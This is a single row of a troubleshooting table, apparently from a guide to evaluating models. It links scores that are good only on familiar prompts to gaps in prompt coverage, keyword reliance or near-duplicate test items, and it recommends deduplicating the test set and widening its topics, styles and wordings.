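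| Scores are good on familiar prompts only | Missing kinds of prompt, reliance on keywords, or near-duplicates in the test set | Remove the duplicates, then add new topics, styles and wordings |
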